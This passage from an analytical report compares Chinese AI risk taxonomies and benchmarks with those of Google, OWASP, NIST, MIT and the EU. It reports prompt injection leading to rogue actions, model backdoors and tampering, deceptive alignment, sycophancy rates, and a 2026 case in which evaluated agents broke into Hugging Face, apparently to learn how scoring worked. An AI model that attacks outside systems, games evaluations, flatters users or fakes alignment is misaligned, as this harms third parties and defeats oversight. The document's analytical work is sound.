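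CAICT has its own figures for hallucination, an older problem. Its AI institute found false or unfaithful output in more than 10% of cases for language models and more than 30% for multimodal models, which also handle images or sound. CAICT distinguishes answers that contradict the facts from answers that contradict the user's input or the earlier conversation. It does not give separate rates for these two types of error, name the models or say how hard the questions were. The figures support keeping hallucination on the list of key risks, but a hospital cannot use them to estimate how often its own system will be wrong.

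### From categories to test scores

CAICT had already begun to turn its categories into tests in April 2024, when it launched the AI Safety Benchmark with the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), a Chinese industry body. At the end of that year, the benchmark had more than 500,000 test inputs for content safety. By the January 2026 report, it had more than a million items covering over 30 types of risk, grouped under red lines, data security and social ethics.

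Version 2.0 of the benchmark, from 2025, has five dimensions: content, protection, application, scenario and frontier. None is named after training data, which outsiders can rarely inspect. The benchmark also covers particular uses, such as writing code. For models that do this, CAICT built a set of more than 15,000 items in nine programming languages, using fragments of real open-source projects and 13 attack methods.

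In November 2026, CAICT published results on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users when it should not. The test checked whether models kept to the facts, their own judgement and their principles. TMTPost's *AI Safety Benchmark大模型迎合谄媚风险测试2026 Q3版结果发布* (2026) reports a mean rate of 9.4% across 26 models and a highest rate of 25.5%. Fourteen models were above 10%, 11 were below 5%, and one was in between. Sycophancy is therefore avoidable in large models, at least at the level this test can detect. TMTPost does not name the models, so buyers cannot use the results to choose one.

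CAICT ran the test with reference to the *工业和信息化领域人工智能安全评测框架（2026版）*, a 2026 framework for evaluating AI safety in industry and information technology, which MIIT oversees. No public text of the framework is known, so its categories and their influence on the test are unclear.

The National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, which like CAICT is an institute under MIIT, is now building a second benchmark. Zhu's *大模型安全测评基准共建行动正式启动* (2026) reports that the centre began recruiting partners in July 2026. The benchmark's six dimensions are content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, adds that it will cover 31 risks in five categories. TC260's list has the same numbers of risks and categories, so the centre is probably testing for the regulators'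 risks, although Chen does not make the connection.

The centre justified the project by saying existing frameworks did not meet current needs. CAICT had complained six months earlier that the industry lacked a common test. Two benchmarks from institutes under the same ministry could make that problem worse, unless they share questions or scoring methods.

### Pledges and a voluntary standard

CAICT and AIIA released the AI Safety Commitments in December 2024, and 22 companies had signed them by the January 2026 report. The six commitments cover risk management, model security, data security, infrastructure security, transparency, and research on frontier safety. In July 2025, 18 companies disclosed 43 practices, such as how they organise their safety teams, test for attacks and respond to emergencies. CAICT presents outside testing as a future way to verify such disclosures, which suggests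 that nobody had checked them systematically.

The most detailed document is YD/T 7173-2026, an industry standard that CAICT wrote with 22 universities, research institutes and companies. MIIT approved it in July 2026, and it took effect on 1 November. Song (2026), in *推动AI强化安全治理能力，行业标准明确可问责性等八大维度*, describes its four grades of risk as severe, high, medium and low. A small financial loss or minor damage to a company's reputation is low risk, while a halt to key operations or a leak of critical data is severe. The grades depend on impact, which avoids the awkward "reverse" definition in the 2024 report.

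The standard also includes a checklist that links each type of risk to possible sources and to the abilities a company needs to control them. Under application services, for example, the sources include processing personal information without consent and failing to tell people about a model's limits. Companies must show that they can control risk in eight respects. Six of these, including fairness, controllability and accountability, were among the 13 properties in the 2024 report. Accountability includes an independent audit of the system.

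Like the national standard on generative AI, YD/T 7173-2026 is a recommended standard, so it applies only to companies that adopt it. None of the other instruments is known to bind developers either. TC260 offers its Framework as a basis for consensus, the Commitments are voluntary, and CAICT has no power to punish a company for a bad benchmark score. Developers' legal duties still come from rules such as the Interim Measures. Regulators or large customers could give the new standard more force by asking companies to follow it, much as the filing process did for TC260's safety requirements. So far, Song reports only that CAICT plans trials in fields such as finance and medicine.

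## Comparison with American, European and international risk taxonomies

Like Alibaba Cloud and CAICT, Google divides an AI system into four parts. Its Secure AI Framework (SAIF), a guide for people who protect AI products, includes a risk map covering data, infrastructure, model and application, on which Google (2025) places 15 risks. Google has since given the underlying data to an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), which published its own version in September 2025, according to CoSAI's *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI* (2025).

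### Google's map and OWASP's ranking

The four parts match almost one for one, but their contents differ. Google's *SAIF risk map components* puts plugins in the application component, while the 2024 report puts them in the platform layer. Google includes input and output filters in the model component, but the report places them in the application layer. Google counts training and evaluation as infrastructure, whereas the report covers tests for robustness and bias in the model layer.

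The lists of risks differ more. Five of the report's 16 key risks have no entry in Google's *Risks*: low-quality data, lack of diversity, hallucination, bias and poor explainability. Google mentions hallucination only to define the limits of a privacy risk. Correctly guessing a person's sexual orientation can be a privacy incident, but a wrong guess is a factual error. Google also lists model theft, copying a model by querying it many times, and queries designed to overload a system, none of which is a key risk in the 2024 report. The lists probably differ because SAIF is a security framework, while Alibaba Cloud and CAICT wrote about *anquan*, which also covers accidents.

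The 2024 report leaves no obvious category for an attack in which somebody swaps a stored model for a tampered one. Google classes this attack as "Model Source Tampering", which covers changes to a model's code or weights (its learned parameters). The class also includes backdoors in the network's design, which can survive full retraining.

Google's *SAIF Risk Map* also handles overlap better than a scheme that gives each risk only one place, because it marks where every risk enters the system, where people can notice it and where they can reduce it. Poisoned data, for example, may enter from a public website and go unnoticed until the finished model misbehaves, but the best defences against it are early checks on data and access.

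Google's map is useful for the example of the email assistant with a hidden instruction because it separates two risks. The first, prompt injection, is inherent in the model, because a model can mistake the text it is reading for instructions. The second, "Rogue Actions", covers the deleted inbox and enters when a developer connects a plugin. The 2024 report assigns no owners to its layers, but Google identifies who can address each risk, whether the model's creator, the company building on the model, or both. Both can work on prompt injection, but the company building on the model has to deal with rogue actions.

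OWASP, an open community of software security specialists, ranks technical weaknesses instead of mapping a system. Its current Top 10 for applications built on large language models came out in August 2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the order:

1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency (too much power to act)
4. Supply chain risks
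5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses (flaws in how a system stores and looks up text)
10. Improper output handling

The list mixes several ways of sorting risks. Prompt injection is a method of attack, misinformation is a result, and the supply chain is a place where flaws enter. This matters little for a checklist, but it makes the list, like the four layers, a weak basis for counting incidents.

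The ranking rests on better evidence than the 2024 report's two grades. According to OWASP (2026), this edition compared expert opinion with thousands of real incidents. Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity, a supporter of the project, says the experts and the incident data agreed most clearly on excessive agency. That risk rose from sixth place to third, the biggest move on the list according to Superblocks' *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*. But incident records include only events that have happened and been reported, so they give no weight to a disaster that has yet to occur.

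### Schemes based on harm, cause or severity

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary Generative AI Profile, known as AI 600-1, in July 2024. Most of its 12 risks are harms or kinds of harmful output, such as biased results, loss of privacy and abusive content. One covers information that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Another, "human-AI configuration", includes overreliance and emotional attachment, which CAICT took up only in later work. A few of the 12 concern the system itself, including information security and components from other suppliers.

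The MIT AI Risk Repository began in 2024 as a collection of 777 risks from 43 earlier documents. It classifies each risk by cause and by subject. The causal categories record whether a human or an AI acted, whether the harm was intended, and whether it arose before or after deployment. The seven subject areas include misinformation and malicious use. Poisoning a data set is a deliberate human act before deployment, while a false answer is usually an unintended act by an AI after deployment. This classification helps researchers find gaps in the literature, but it doesn't show engineers which component failed.

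Two other documents give much more attention to severe risks. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (July 2025) names four in its chapter for the most capable models: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (also on NIST's list), loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use the code to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review with a second edition in February 2026, covers a broader range of risks, which it divides into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole.

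### Three cases in seven schemes

The table places three problems in the nearest class of each scheme: a chatbot gives a patient false medical advice, a plugin has a security flaw, and a model helps somebody make a biological weapon.

| Scheme | False medical advice | Flawed plugin | Help with a biological weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 report | Model: hallucination | Platform: plugin risks | Application: malicious use or harmful output |
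| Google | No class for factual errors | Application: insecure integrated component | No class; prompt injection if the user tricked the model |
| OWASP | Misinformation | Supply chain; excessive agency if the plugin can do too much | No class; prompt injection if the user tricked the model |
| NIST | Confabulation (its word for hallucination) | Component integration; information security | Weapons information or capabilities |
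| MIT | Misinformation | Security vulnerabilities and attacks | Malicious use: weapons and mass harm |
| EU code | Outside the four named risks | Outside the four named risks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks |
| International report | Malfunctions: reliability | No class of its own | Malicious use: biological and chemical weapons |

The 2024 report could help a hospital deal with false medical advice, because its class for this risk leads to specific remedies such as document retrieval. Google's map would help the hospital secure its plugins, but would give it little reason to check whether the answers were true. NIST's taxonomy has a class for all three cases but is less useful for finding the faulty part, because "confabulation" covers a wrong answer whether the cause was poor data or a failed document search.

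The EU code leaves out flawed plugins, although a capable agent can do serious damage through one. That makes sense for a code addressed to the developers of the most capable models, who often have no control over other companies' plugins. But a regulator who looked only at the code's four named risks could miss the easiest place to stop an attack.

The 2024 report is weakest on the biological weapon case. The case would fall under malicious use, a category that also covers every other harmful purpose a user might have. The main remedies the report offers for malicious use are account monitoring and a user agreement. A careful person with a normal-looking account could pass the monitoring and ignore the agreement, and a downloadable model has no accounts to monitor.

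Taxonomies that share a class for weapons can also differ in how they test for the risk. A content test checks whether a model answers forbidden questions, while a capability test measures whether a person gets further with the model than with a search engine and a textbook. A model that refuses every question in a content test may still be dangerous if somebody removes its refusal training. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, found that an early version of CAICT's safety benchmark treated hazardous chemicals as a content problem, in the same subcategory as gambling and pornography. CAICT later renamed the wider category "red lines". President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI took the capability approach and also covered how AI could help defend against such weapons.

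### How much the differences are national

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (Zeng et al., 2024) compares what governments and companies restrict. Zeng and colleagues read eight government documents line by line (five Chinese, two from the EU and one American), along with 16 policies from nine AI developers. They grouped the risks by hand rather than with language models, which might have invented some. Their taxonomy has four broad classes, divided into 16 groups, 45 categories and 314 detailed risks.

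The national comparison uses the 45 third-level categories. The Chinese documents cover 23 of them, and the EU documents cover the same number. China's generative AI measures alone cover 20. The paper gives inconsistent counts for the American executive order, 20 in one place and 16 in another.

The category "disrupting social order", which includes subverting state authority and damaging state interests, appeared only in the Chinese rules. Among the companies, only DeepSeek and Baidu, both Chinese, had it in their policies. The other jurisdictions had their own concerns. The American order covered harm to workers from AI, which no company policy mentioned. Only the EU addressed systems that exploit people's weaknesses due to age, disability or social situation. The paper names ten categories common to all three jurisdictions, including privacy violations and discrimination, although it gives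 the total as seven.

DeepSeek's and Baidu's policies covered more than 90% of the categories in the Chinese measures, but they did not mention unsafe autonomous operation or advice in heavily regulated fields such as medicine. Their disclaimers made users bear the risk of inaccurate content, so responsibility for false medical advice falls largely on users, although the 2024 report treats such advice as a fault for engineers to fix.

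The total of 314 is a poor measure of how much anyone worries about a risk, because Zeng and colleagues produced 72 of the detailed risks by combining types of privacy violation with types of data, and another 60 by combining forms of discrimination with protected characteristics. They also excluded documents about general model problems such as hallucination, as well as company plans for testing dangerous capabilities, and their selection rules would probably have excluded the 2024 report too. Their study provides good evidence about prohibited uses but little about how Chinese engineers classify technical faults.

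The same team built AIR-Bench 2024, a test with 5,694 prompts based on the detailed risks. Researchers could use it to compare how well models of the time followed different governments' rules. It is now mainly of historical interest, because newer models have replaced the ones it tested and the American order behind part of the taxonomy is no longer in force.

Siddiqui and colleagues examined whether a given risk had the same meaning in Chinese and American documents. They collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents in April 2024, before the 2024 report came out, and coded 430 passages. Two researchers independently graded the overlap on each topic and settled disagreements by discussion.

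| Overlap | Risks |
|---|---|
| Strong | Limited transparency for users, poor reliability |
| Moderate | Weak robustness, bias, poor explainability, dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity |
| Weak | Privacy |

Privacy is among the shared categories in AIR 2024 but has the weakest overlap here. The two results are compatible because two countries can both regulate privacy and still disagree about what it requires. AIR 2024 recorded whether a topic appeared in the rules, while Siddiqui and colleagues judged whether both sides understood and emphasised it in similar ways.

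There are also differences in the areas graded moderate. American and Chinese developers both tested for bias, but the Chinese company Baichuan acknowledged that its models might not account for biases that matter outside China. Chinese documents tended to treat poor explainability as an inherent problem of AI, which fits its place among the 16 key risks. American documents expressed more optimism about fixing it. NIST defines robustness as maintaining performance under "a variety of circumstances", a looser standard than the 2024 report's.

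Among dangerous capabilities, the researchers found fairly strong overlap between Chinese and American documents on chemical and biological weapons. American documents much more often discussed models that copy themselves or escape human control, although some Chinese documents did too. The sample limits these findings because it contained 13 Chinese corporate documents and only three American ones, and many of the American passages came from the executive order. The grades are expert judgements, with no formal measure of how consistently the researchers coded the text.

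### Risks without a layer

The main objection to the four layers is that they have no class for dangerous capabilities or for a model that acts against its operators. The 2024 report mostly covers defects and attackers, but a model with clean data, patched software and accurate answers can still help someone build a weapon. Reducing hallucination could even make that help more dangerous. A model that acts against its operators may also perform very well on tests of accuracy and robustness.

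The lack of a long section on rare catastrophes is defensible because the report's stated aim was to cover the basic safety challenges that large models share. In early 2024, a bank or hospital setting up a chatbot was far more likely to have trouble with a plugin that leaked data than with a model resisting control, so such a section would have been of little use to its engineers.

The 2024 Large Model Security Report also warns that training could produce "deceptive" alignment. The "reward model", which learns from people's ratings and then scores the main model's answers, may learn a deceptive strategy, so that the main model only appears to share human values. The report calls for more reliable methods. But the warning is one sentence about the limits of a remedy, and the report does not list the problem among its key risks.

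The defence only partly justifies the omission. The report's goal for the model layer is a model that always stays under control, and controllability is one of its 13 properties, but loss of control is not among its key risks. An engineer could therefore address every listed risk without testing whether the model stays under control.

A recent case tests both arguments. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR concluded in August, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. The layers would help with part of the repair, because weak isolation and excessive permissions belong in the platform layer, and fixing them could stop a similar attack whatever the agents'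 aim. But the list has no good class for the agents' decision to attack an outside company, since malicious use requires a malicious user and weak robustness requires an unusual or crafted input. The objection therefore still holds, and the defence has weakened as companies give more work to agents.

Western security lists also struggle with this problem. Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment* divides rogue actions into accidents, such as reasoning errors, and manipulation by outsiders. An agent that deliberately breaks into a system to learn about its test fits neither category well. OWASP has come closer with a separate list for agents, which *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced in December 2025. Its last entry is "Rogue Agents", which Penha's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic* summarises as a loss of control or new unsafe behaviour that takes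 an agent outside its intended limits. Internationally, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a separate section on assessing loss-of-control risk.

### Why one list cannot represent a country

Chinese institutions classified AI risk differently even in 2024. TC260's 31 risks concerned content, while the report's four layers were parts of a system. The classes missing from the report therefore shouldn't be read as "the Chinese view" of AI risk. TC260's current framework covers escape from human control, and CAICT has since written about models that resist shutdown.

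The 2024 report also draws on foreign sources. Alibaba Cloud and CAICT say that their safety goals draw on both Chinese and foreign AI ethics principles, and they name Microsoft and Google among the companies that have issued such principles. They recommend an OWASP standard for checking what users send to plugins. Their chapter on using models for cyber defence follows the sequence of identifying, protecting, detecting, responding and recovering that NIST popularised.

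Western taxonomies also differ from one another. Google and NIST are both American, but Google's map has no class for weapons or bias, while NIST's profile has both. In its basic structure, Google's map is closer to the Chinese report than to NIST's profile. The purpose of each scheme explains these differences better than its country of origin does. Google's map and the 2024 report are meant for people who build and protect AI systems, while NIST's profile is meant for organisations that must manage many kinds of harm.
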